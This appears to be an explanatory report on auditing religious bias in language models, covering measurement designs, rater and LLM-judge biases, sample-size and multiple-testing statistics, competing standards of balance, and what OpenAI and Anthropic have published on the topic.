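If a model favoured the insulting version in 24 of 37 pairs, the group would score 0.65. If the model had no tendency either way, the group would score about 0.5. Each group goes into the same sentences, so the groups' scores are comparable.

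Marginalised groups generally scored worse than dominant ones, as a majority effect would predict. Religion was a partial exception. These are the five religious identities with the worst average scores in each place, starting with the worst:

| Place | Worst-scoring identities |
|---|---|
| Arab world | Quranist, Sunni, Christian, Yazidi, Ismaili |
| Egypt | Sunni, Quranist, no religion, Christian, agnostic |
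| United States | Druze, Jehovah's Witness, Buddhist, Catholic, Unitarian |
| Britain | Buddhist, Presbyterian, Catholic, Protestant, Christian |
| Germany | Buddhist, Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Evangelical |

Sunnis are the majority in Egypt and in the Arab world, yet they had the worst score in one and the second worst in the other. Christians also scored poorly in Britain and Germany. Elsafoury and Hartmann suggest that Arabic models learned negative stereotypes of Sunnis from translated Western news, and that English models learned about Catholics and Protestants partly from accounts of conflict in Ireland. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not search the training text to test them.

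The ranking also depends on the measure. When the researchers had newer models complete sentences and counted the offensive words, the five groups with the worst scores in the Arab world were Buddhists, Sufis, Hindus, Druze and Yazidis. Sunnis were not among them. This measure is also flawed, because the Arabic word list had only about a third as many entries as the English one, and some of the Arabic list's entries were English words.

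Some of the most neglected groups had particularly low hostility scores in the Arab world, including Ahmadis, a small Muslim minority, and the Muhamasheen, a marginalised community in Yemen. The researchers think the training data may have contained so little about these groups that the models formed no associations with them, good or bad. A low score may therefore be a sign of omission, and a model could pass this test with almost no information about Ahmadi beliefs.

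The results for Catholics show that how models treat a group in one respect is a poor guide to how they treat it in another. Catholics were among the five worst-scoring religious identities in the United States in this study, but all 20 models in the conversion study favoured them. The conversion study used different, more recent models, but it also asked a different question. Text about sectarian violence could lead models to associate Catholics with insults, while many warm accounts by converts could lead them to make joining the Church sound attractive.

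### Swapping the group in decisions about people

Unequal treatment does more direct harm when a model helps decide who gets a loan or a job. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) propose a test for such cases in *MIRAGE*. They describe the numerical results in their draft as placeholders, so only the test's design is useful for now.

It has 1,200 basic prompts, each in five versions that describe a person as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. Some prompts ask the model to continue a text, as in the GPT-3 test with two Muslims, and some ask it to reason step by step first. Others give the model a case file and ask it to screen a job applicant, assess a loan, moderate a post or summarise an asylum claim. The evidence in each file is deliberately ambiguous, because religion is unlikely to affect the decision in a clear-cut case.

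Software rejects prompts in which another detail, such as a place name, already suggests a religion, and five people check that each swap sounds natural. The researchers also insert news articles before some questions and compare neutral news with old and recent reports of conflict. This tests whether a chatbot that searches the news treats Muslims worse when conflict is in the headlines.

For the decisions, MIRAGE converts each outcome to a score s between 0 and 1 and calculates

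decision asymmetry = 100 × average of |s(Muslim) − s(control)|

where the control is the same case with another identity. Suppose a model gives a Muslim applicant 0.8 and a matched Christian 0.5, then gives another Muslim 0.4 and another Christian 0.7. The decision asymmetry is 30 points, although neither group did better overall. A model that approved or declined every application by tossing a coin would score about 50.

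Mohammad and Sheikh also plan to report the signed difference, which is 0 in this example and would average about 0 for the coin toss. The signed difference is better evidence of discrimination against a group. The unsigned difference needs the kind of comparison that Yang and colleagues recommend, using a reworded version of the same application that leaves the applicant's religion unchanged. MIRAGE also has no version that omits religion, since "secular" is itself an identity. Adding one would show whether the model treats an applicant of no stated religion like a Christian, like a secular person, or unlike any other applicant in the test.

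## Prompts, judges and sample sizes in an audit

An audit is a planned test of a model by people who may have no access to its training data or internals. Suppose a small team wants to know how a chatbot treats Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Sikhs in India when nobody mentions a religion. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before collecting any answers, publish the hypothesis and the reference distribution. The team might predict that the model will give Muslims, Christians and Sikhs less than their census shares of 14, 2 and 2%, and decide that it will call a shortfall of half serious.
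2. Write the prompts with several members of each group, who can spot wording that gives a religion away. A request for a wedding on "an auspicious date", for example, already suggests Hindus.
3. Phrase ten situations, such as a wedding, a funeral and a new baby, in ten ways each, because wording can change a model's answers as it does in survey tests. Then translate the 100 prompts into Hindi and have members of all four groups check them. "Shaadi" is an everyday word for a wedding, while "vivah" sounds more Hindu and "nikah" is Muslim.
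4. Run every prompt 15 times, each in a new conversation. This gives 1,500 answers per language.
5. Remove the model's name, shuffle the answers and give them to scorers who do not know the hypothesis.
6. Report every group's share with its interval, including any group that never appeared. Count refusals and unclear answers separately.

The same plan works for factual questions or paired prompts, except that the team chooses how many questions each group gets. The team should compare results between languages as well as average them, because a model that is biased in opposite directions in English and Hindi would look fair on average. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models in English and Mandarin and checked whether a model's bias in a given scenario was similar in both.

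### Who should score the answers

Research on offensive posts shows how much the choice of scorer can matter. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims and Jews. Each post got three ratings from members of the group it was about and three from outsiders. The two sides disagreed about whether a post was toxic 27.5% of the time. Outsiders tended to see harm in posts about Jews where Jewish raters saw none, but more often missed harm that Asian raters saw in posts about Asians. The two kinds of disagreement were more balanced for posts about Muslims.

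Chance accounts for some of that 27.5%. If 70% of insiders and 70% of outsiders would call a post toxic, majority votes by two panels of three would still conflict 34% of the time. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real difference, since chance alone would not make outsiders consistently harsher about one group and more lenient about another.

One member cannot speak for a whole group. The raters' agreement beyond chance was only 0.34 out of 1 for posts about Muslims and 0.41 for posts about Jews. A team in India would want Sunni and Shia raters, and Christians from more than one church.

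Disagreement between raters does not show who is right. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) checked raters' guesses about a writer's emotions against the writer's own account. Raters from the writer's group guessed somewhat more accurately than outsiders.

The team should assign answers to raters at random. *Who and What?* (2026) found an apparent link between Hindu raters and low hatefulness scores for texts full of slang and misspellings, but those texts happened to have more Hindu raters, who tended to find them harmless.

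Outside experts are most useful for checking facts. A scholar of Sikhism can check a description of the wedding rite but has less authority on whether it makes Sikhs sound exotic. Experts can also introduce a majority view, as when a specialist in Sunni law writes the answer key for questions about "Islam". It makes sense for experts from each branch of a religion to write the key, members of the group to rate framing and omission, and an LLM judge to rate the bulk of the answers once people have checked its ratings.

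Researchers often don't test their LLM judges for demographic bias. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covered 49 studies, only one of which did so. The median number of human evaluators was two.

### The judge in the conversion study

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to score all 3,640 answers about changing religion. The researchers chose it after comparing six candidate judges, because its scores were consistent when repeated and agreed with those of the other five. Agreement with other models is a doubtful reason for choosing a judge, because if the models share a bias, the one that agrees most with the others probably shares it too. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 20 models under test.

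Six people from the research group then scored 28 answers, four for each of the judge's seven possible scores. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers. The correlation was 0.96 among the six people and 0.90 between the judge and their consensus. The judge was within one point of the consensus in 88% of the comparisons.

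The researchers' choice of answers probably raised these figures. Scores spread evenly from 1 to 7 have a variance of 4, so a correlation of 0.90 implies an error variance of about 0.44, because 4 / 4.44 = 0.90. If most of the 3,640 answers were lukewarm and their scores had a variance of only 1, the same judge's correlation would be 1 / 1.44 = 0.69. The sample is also small, so treating 0.90 as an ordinary correlation gives a 95% interval from about 0.79 to 0.95.

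A bigger problem is that the 28 answers cover 14 religions, an average of two for each religion the user might join. The check shows that the judge identifies encouragement much as people do, but with so few answers per religion it cannot show that the judge is equally accurate for Sikhism and Catholicism, which the ranking of religions depends on.

The researchers found one systematic disagreement between the judge and people. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often suggested that the user could blend two faiths, and the judge scored its answers 0.8 points higher than people did. The researchers write that people read blending as strong encouragement, because the user gains new beliefs, while the judge read it as discouragement, because the user keeps the old ones. But that would make the judge's scores lower, not higher. A printed example fits the 0.8 figure better than it fits the explanation. Gemini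 called a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith "a harmonious spiritual evolution", and people gave the answer 5.7 on average while the judge gave it 7.

An error in either direction could affect some religions more than others. The Bahá'í Faith teaches that the major religions share a divine source, so a model can easily present joining it as an addition to an old faith, which is much harder to do with Jehovah's Witnesses. If the error is confined to Gemini, it has little effect on the ranking, because a 0.8-point change in one model's joining scores moves the average of 20 models by 0.04. The error matters more for a Gemini user, or if other models also suggest blending.

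The six raters also knew that the study was about bias, and the judge's instructions described the task as detecting bias. The check would have been stronger if the raters had not known the purpose and had included some Bahá'ís and Jehovah's Witnesses.

### When the judge shares the bias

A judge can agree well with people overall and still misjudge one group. In this invented example, a model is equally accurate about Hindu and Sikh customs, but the judge knows less about Sikh ones:

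| | Hindu questions | Sikh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 95% | 75% |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 90% | 90% |
| Answers judged correct | 78% | 62% |

The last row comes from

judged share = true share × a + (1 − true share) × (1 − r)

where a is the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers and r the rate at which it rejects wrong ones. The judge has created a gap of 16 points where none exists.

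*CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that LLM judges rejected 25 to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had labelled simply correct. If an answer key follows the majority's practice, a judge could make the same error by rejecting a correct description of a minority's practice because it differs from the key.

If people label a sample of the answers, the team can estimate a and r and turn the formula round. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction:

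true share = (judged share + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

For Sikh questions this gives (0.62 − 0.10) / 0.65 = 0.80, which is correct. But the team has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each group. If the team used the average acceptance rate of 85% for both, it would get 91% for Hindu questions and 69% for Sikh ones, widening the false gap from 16 points to 21.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two models on biology questions. One judge graded the first model's answers much less accurately than the second's. In such cases, applying the same correction to both models could rank the wrong one higher with high confidence.

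The group on which the judge is least accurate needs the most human labels. Suppose people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers for each group. Lee and colleagues' formula would still give the corrected figure a margin of error of about 4 points for Hindu questions and 11 for Sikh ones, however many answers the judge scored.

Adding a second LLM judge helps only to a limited extent, because both judges can make the same mistakes. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors. *IslamicTurathBench* used two judges and sent an answer to a third when their scores differed by more than 0.2, which happened with 18.4% of the open-ended answers. This procedure can catch a mistake made by only one judge, since a shared mistake doesn't make the scores differ.

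In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments for hatefulness and compared the results with a scale built from human ratings. All nine rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than the scale predicted, while most did so less readily for comments about gay people. The human raters could have been too lenient about comments on Muslims, so the difference is not necessarily a model error. Comparing the models only with one another would not have revealed it, because all nine shared the same tendency.

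A team also cannot replace a Sikh rater by telling a judge model to answer as a Sikh. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models as judges of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without an assigned identity, the judges generally matched White, college-educated raters best. Telling post-trained judges to answer as a Black person moved their ratings further from those of Black raters. On offensiveness, the judges exaggerated a real difference: Black raters scored texts 0.052 above the average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the judges' scores by 0.080. The study did not test religion.

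A better way to check a judge is to give it answers with known faults. The team could write one answer that presents Hindu weddings as "Indian weddings" and another that presents Sikh weddings that way. If the judge flags only the second, it has the bias it is supposed to detect. The team can also take an answer whose advice would suit either religion, such as "talk to people who have left as well as people who have stayed", swap the religion it names, and see whether the score changes.

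Some scores will change even when nothing is swapped. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) had the same judge score 200 answers twice, and the verdict on stereotyping changed for 6% of them, even at a temperature of 0. A swap is therefore evidence of an effect only if it changes clearly more verdicts than a repeat does.

### How many answers a small group needs

If a group should appear in a share p of the stories, the chance that it is missing from n independent stories is

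(1 − p)ⁿ

If a group should appear in 1% of stories, an unbiased model will still leave it out of 37% of 100-story samples, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. With 300 stories per sample, this falls to about 5%. The group's absence from 100 stories is therefore weak evidence of bias.

Measuring a small group's share takes far more stories than seeing the group appear once. The last column below shows roughly how many stories an audit needs for an 80% chance of detecting that a model gives a group only half its share, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

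| Fair share | Missing from 100 | Missing from 300 | Stories to detect a halved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (Muslims in India) | almost never | almost never | 160 |
| 2% (Christians or Sikhs) | 13% | 0.2% | 1,300 |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 2,600 |
| 0.4% (Jains) | 67% | 30% | 6,500 |

The simple interval formula from the GPT-3 example breaks down for small groups. If a group appears in none of 100 stories, its margin is zero, as though the team had proved that the model never mentions the group. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) both recommend the Wilson interval for small samples of yes-or-no data:

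(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share and z is 1.96. If a group appears in none of 100 stories, the interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. If it appears in three of 300, the interval runs from 0.3 to 2.9%, so a group that makes up 1% of the population might be getting anywhere from a third of its fair share to nearly three times its fair share.

These figures assume independent stories, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If each of the prompts runs m times and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the effective sample size is approximately

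n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the plan's 1,500 English answers provide about as much information as 625 independent answers. That is plenty for Muslims but too few for Christians and Sikhs. Running 300 prompts five times each would produce the same number of answers but be equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones, so adding new wordings is more useful than adding runs.

The analysis has to account for this too. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had about two billion data points, enough to make almost any difference statistically significant, so it averaged the scores for each person or thing named in the prompts before testing. The Indian team could similarly calculate each group's share for every prompt and use the prompt as the unit of analysis.

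Estimates for small groups are also sensitive to scoring errors. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of non-Jain stories as Jain, a model that never writes about Jains will appear to do so in 1% of its stories, more than twice the Jain share of the population. People should check every story that the judge assigns to a small group, along with a random sample of the rest.

Naming the group in the question may be more practical for the smallest groups. The team can then ask 200 questions about Jains as easily as 200 about Hindus, although this tests what the model knows or advises rather than its defaults. A sample of 200 questions still has a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for the 88 questions in SectEval.

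### Testing many groups and models

An audit of four groups, two languages and six models involves 48 tests. If the models were perfectly fair and the tests independent, the usual 5% threshold would still produce two or three significant results on average, with a 91% chance of at least one. A team that reported only its most striking result could then nearly always claim to have found bias, even though none existed.

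The Bonferroni correction guards against this, and two other methods do so less strictly. Suppose the tests for four groups give these p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model is fair:

| Group | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Sikhs | 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
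| Christians | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| Hindus | 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni accepts only the result for Muslims. Holm's method, which starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first failure, also accepts the result for Sikhs. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts every result up to the largest p-value that meets its threshold, which adds the result for Christians. It limits the expected proportion of false findings among those reported.

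*Talent or Luck?* (2025) uses Benjamini–Hochberg for its main results and Holm as a stricter check. Using Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for a broad search, but a team about to accuse a company of disfavouring Sikhs should probably rely on Holm.

Deciding in advance which tests to group together matters more than the choice of method for correcting for multiple tests. Mohammad and Sheikh plan 72 tests of whether various remedies reduce violent completions and 96 of whether they reduce unequal decisions, and correct each set separately. Someone who chose the sets after seeing the results could make them small enough for a favourite finding to remain significant after correction.

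Correcting for multiple comparisons can remove most of an audit's apparent findings. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports 720 comparisons of how well models answered exam questions when playing people of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant backgrounds. Five were significant before correction and two after.

Stricter thresholds also make real differences harder to detect, especially for small groups. A non-significant result for Sikhs may mean only that the audit had too few answers, so the report should give the confidence interval as well as whether the result was significant.

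### What to record

A model's name may not identify what the team tested. tairc, in *Version Drift*, a newsletter article, points out that Google's "latest" names move to a new model when one comes out, while OpenAI offers dated versions that developers can keep using. For each answer, the team should record:

- the full model identifier and the date
- the complete system prompt, which is the hidden text that instructs the model before the user writes anything
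- the temperature, reasoning effort and length limit, and whether the model could search the web
- the exact prompt and its language
- any failed attempts and retries

The AllFaith omission benchmark left the system prompt blank, according to *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*. This makes the test easy to repeat, but a company's own app may add instructions, memories of earlier chats or the user's location. To learn what ordinary users see, a team has to test the app as well and accept that it cannot record everything the app adds.

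An audit should keep the same records for the judge, including the order of its questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to rate comments as hateful. In the most affected model, the odds of choosing the next more hateful rating fell by almost half.

The team should also keep every answer, the human labels and the code that produced the results. Once a company retires a model, nobody can run the prompts on it again. Other researchers could still have Sikh raters rescore the saved answers, or check whether a newer judge gives a different result.

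## What counts as balance, and what an audit cannot settle

An auditor with good prompts and careful scorers still has to decide what a fair answer would look like. For example, a balanced answer to "What happens after we die?", a question in the AllFaith omission benchmark, could give each group space in proportion to its numbers, treat all groups alike, cover every reasonable view, or suit the person who asked. An answer that meets one of these standards can fail the others.

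### Four standards for one question

Suppose a chatbot has 300 words for its answer. The table divides those words first by each group's share of the world's population, using Pew Research Center's estimates for 2020, and then equally.

| Group | Share of population | Words by population | Words if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | 86 | 43 |
| Muslims | 25.6% | 77 | 43 |
| No religion | 24.2% | 73 | 43 |
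| Hindus | 14.9% | 45 | 43 |
| Buddhists | 4.1% | 12 | 43 |
| Jews | 0.2% | less than 1 | 43 |
| All others | 2.2% | 7 | 43 |

Dividing the space by population accurately shows readers how common each religion is, and nobody at an AI company has to decide which religions deserve attention. But it leaves about half a word for Judaism and 12 words for explaining the Buddhist idea of rebirth without a permanent soul. More than half of the answer goes to Christianity and Islam, whose main teachings about death are broadly similar.

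Proportion works better for a series of stories, such as the 50 weddings for Indian schoolbooks, than for questions like the one about death. If a model answered that question from a single tradition each time, chosen in proportion to population, it would give a Christian answer to 29% of the people who asked, including 29% of the Hindus.

The case for equal treatment is that a belief doesn't become more worth explaining because more people hold it. But a reader who sees 43 words each on Judaism and Christianity might think the two are about equally common, when Christians outnumber Jews by more than 100 to 1. Stating how many followers each religion has would prevent this.

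Deciding what counts as one group is harder. Five of the 14 categories in the conversion study are branches of Christianity or churches that consider themselves Christian, while Hindus have one. If each category got equal space, Christianity would get 36%, more than its share of the world's population, and Hinduism would get 7%, about half its share. Equal treatment is easier to apply to tone. A model can write that Christians, Hindus and atheists all "believe" something, rather than that one group "knows" and another "claims".

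A model can also organise its answer by view instead of by group. Most views about death fall under a few headings: God judges people and they live on, people return in another life, the dead remain near their descendants, death is the end, or nobody can know. This covers the range without describing heaven twice, and it includes ancestor veneration, which a list of the largest religions would leave out.

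Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable and how finely to divide them. Jehovah's Witnesses teach that the dead are unconscious until a resurrection and that there is no hell of torment, so a heading that says Christians go to heaven or hell would misrepresent them. Many people with no religion believe in some kind of afterlife. A full survey of beliefs may also be the wrong reply to someone whose mother has just died.

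A religious user may be better served by an answer from their own tradition. FaithfulBench showed how much one line about the user's faith can improve advice. But if the user hasn't mentioned a religion, personalising answers by guessing one can produce majoritarian bias. A model that assumed every user in India was Hindu would be right about 80% of the time and wrong for every Muslim, Christian and Sikh. Guessing from earlier chats is also risky, because someone who often asks about Islam may be studying the religion or may have left it.

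Even when a model guesses the religion correctly, it is unclear whose version of that religion it should give. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion whom Brown interviewed, asks whether a group that trains a chatbot to represent a faith also shapes how users interpret that faith. When scholars disagree, Raza Merchant has his Shia chatbot, hyder.ai, identify which position it is following.

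### Pluralistic alignment

Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models serve people with conflicting values, uses similar standards. Sorensen and colleagues set out three of them in 2024. A model is distributionally pluralistic if its answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. It is Overton pluralistic if a single answer covers the range of reasonable views, and steerably pluralistic if it can take a particular perspective on request. With steering, the model doesn't have to guess the perspective, because the user names it. None of the three standards requires equal treatment of groups, so a model could satisfy all of them and still write about a small religion with less care than about a large one.

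Sorensen and colleagues also argue that standard post-training may reduce distributional pluralism, as *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* notes. That would matter a great deal for wedding stories but less for the question about death, where one answer with several views helps a user more than one view drawn at random.

Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has no meaning until someone specifies which differences matter, and proposes that users, evaluators and affected communities do this before measuring it. For the question about death, one community might care whether the answer mentions hell and another whether it mentions ancestors. Specifying the differences in advance makes the choice visible, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between communities that want incompatible things.

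The best standard probably depends on the task. Population shares are a sensible starting point when a model invents a long series of characters. When a stranger asks a question, it seems better for the model to cover the main views and say roughly how common each one is, though a user's stated religion is a good reason to answer differently. Auditors should name their standard in advance, because a model that chose Shia answers half the time in SectEval would pass a test of equal shares but fail a test of population shares.

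### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Wingate pointed out that religion hardly appears in OpenAI's guidelines (the 2025 Model Spec) or Anthropic's (its constitution). Anyone looking for a policy on religious balance therefore has to work from general principles.

OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that approaching questions objectively remains a strong default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI also added guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand people's intentions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) summarises this guidance as adjusting to a user's history without overgeneralising from it, and using it silently or naturally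 where possible.

These principles can conflict. Suppose a user mentioned being Sikh a month ago and now asks what happens after we die. Using that memory could make the answer more relevant, but if the model switched to Sikh teaching without saying so, the user would get a perspective they had not asked for and might not notice. The model could avoid this by saying that it is including Sikh teaching because the user mentioned being Sikh.

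The revised Spec also has models follow relevant social norms by default. In a country with one dominant religion, those may largely be that religion's norms. According to McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, an earlier version barred models from steering users through selective emphasis or omission. Emphasis and omission are two forms of majoritarian bias, but a model can leave out Shia prayer without steering users.

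Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement than on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that this makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. They want Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions. They also warn that a rule such as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" could teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the user. The same objection applies to a rule that every answer about grief must mention clergy.

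Askell and colleagues also want Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what a user wants. This is sensible for each user but could produce majoritarian bias across all of them. Since most Muslims are Sunni, a stranger who asks "How do Muslims pray?" most likely has Sunni prayer in mind. A model that always chose the most likely interpretation would describe Sunni prayer every time. One of the constitution's examples suggests a way to avoid this. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, and someone who asks how Muslims pray may likewise want to hear about more than one way.

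### When a religious claim conflicts with the evidence

The AllFaith researchers counted the question "How old is the universe?" as a missed chance to mention religion. The question has a factual answer, which none of the four standards can change, because the universe's age doesn't depend on how many people hold a belief. What people believe about its age is a separate question, and a model can answer it accurately without endorsing any of the beliefs.

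The researchers told the language models that sorted candidate questions to discard any that were mainly factual or scientific, which should have excluded this one. In their survey, it had an expectation score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.63 for a question about how to deal with a year of mistakes. But the researchers had told respondents that they were about to read "several ethical, moral or religious questions", which may have led them to expect religion to come up even in an answer about the universe.

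The researchers wanted the answer to mention "young-earth or old-earth creationist perspectives", among other things, but the dispute between the two is mainly a Christian one. A model that added it to every answer about the universe would mention religion more often, but would also present a Christian debate as the religious view. It could also give the impression that religious people generally reject the scientific estimate of the universe's age, although Georges Lemaître, who first proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest.

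The wording of a question can show whether the user wants the facts or an account of a belief. "How do young-earth creationists explain light from distant stars?" is about a belief, and a model can describe the explanations while noting that the evidence contradicts them. "How did light from distant stars reach us in only 6,000 years?" contains a false premise that the model should correct. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

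People disagree about whether science can answer "What happens after we die?" Some think the effects of brain damage show that the mind depends on the brain, which makes "death is the end" close to a scientific finding. To them, listing it beside four other views is false balance. Many believers would reply that brain damage can't show what happens to a soul. An auditor who scores answers to this question has to take a side, or at least show how the scores would change under each position.

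### Limits that remain in a well-designed audit

Official categories can hide disagreements and differences within a group. In India's 2011 census, Dalits counted as Scheduled Castes only if they were Hindu, Sikh or Buddhist. An audit that uses those figures would have to put a Dalit Christian bride in some other caste category. Pakistani law classes Ahmadis as non-Muslims, although they consider themselves Muslims, so an answer about them could count as coverage of Islam or of another religion. Auditors can reduce the problem by letting raters describe their own affiliation, reporting how much members of each group disagree, and repeating the analysis with a second set of categories. A gap that appears under only one set may come from the categories.

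Outsiders also can't trace a gap to its cause without the training data. A company's published principles are little help, because a model may not follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues write that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Companies could let researchers submit searches of the training text and receive counts, without publishing the text itself. They could also give researchers access to versions of a model from before and after each stage of post-training.

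A test without user history may not match the product people use. The AllFaith benchmark used a blank system prompt to imitate a typical user, but a typical user may have months of saved conversations. Researchers could create 50 accounts whose earlier chats mention Sikh festivals and 50 whose chats give no sign of religion, then ask the same questions from all of them. They could also recruit volunteers to ask the questions from their own accounts and share the answers, which would be closer to ordinary use but would make the effect of religion harder to isolate.

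A measured gap also doesn't show that anyone was harmed. To test whether readers form false beliefs, researchers could randomly assign people to read one of two descriptions of prayer, identical except that one says "Muslims" and the other "most Muslims". They could then ask whether all Muslims pray with folded hands. If 40% of the first group and 30% of the second said yes, a study with about 350 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Learning whether Shia employees miss out on holidays as a result would require a study of employers. Helland expects AI's influence to grow as people use it repeatedly and come to trust it, which researchers could test only by following users for months.

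Finally, developers can train a model to pass a published test. A developer could raise a model's AllFaith score to nearly 1 by training it to end every answer with "You could also talk to a faith leader." A model might also be trained on the test unintentionally, since published questions can end up in training text. Askell and colleagues write that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects, so training on 150 questions could change many other answers, for better or worse.

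Researchers can check for this by keeping a random half of their questions secret. If a later model mentioned religion in 90% of its answers to the published half but only 15% of its answers to the secret half, it would probably have learned the test. The 193 questions that the AllFaith researchers left out of their benchmark would not work as the secret half, because they showed a smaller mismatch from the start. Researchers would also have to keep writing new secret questions, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to that company.
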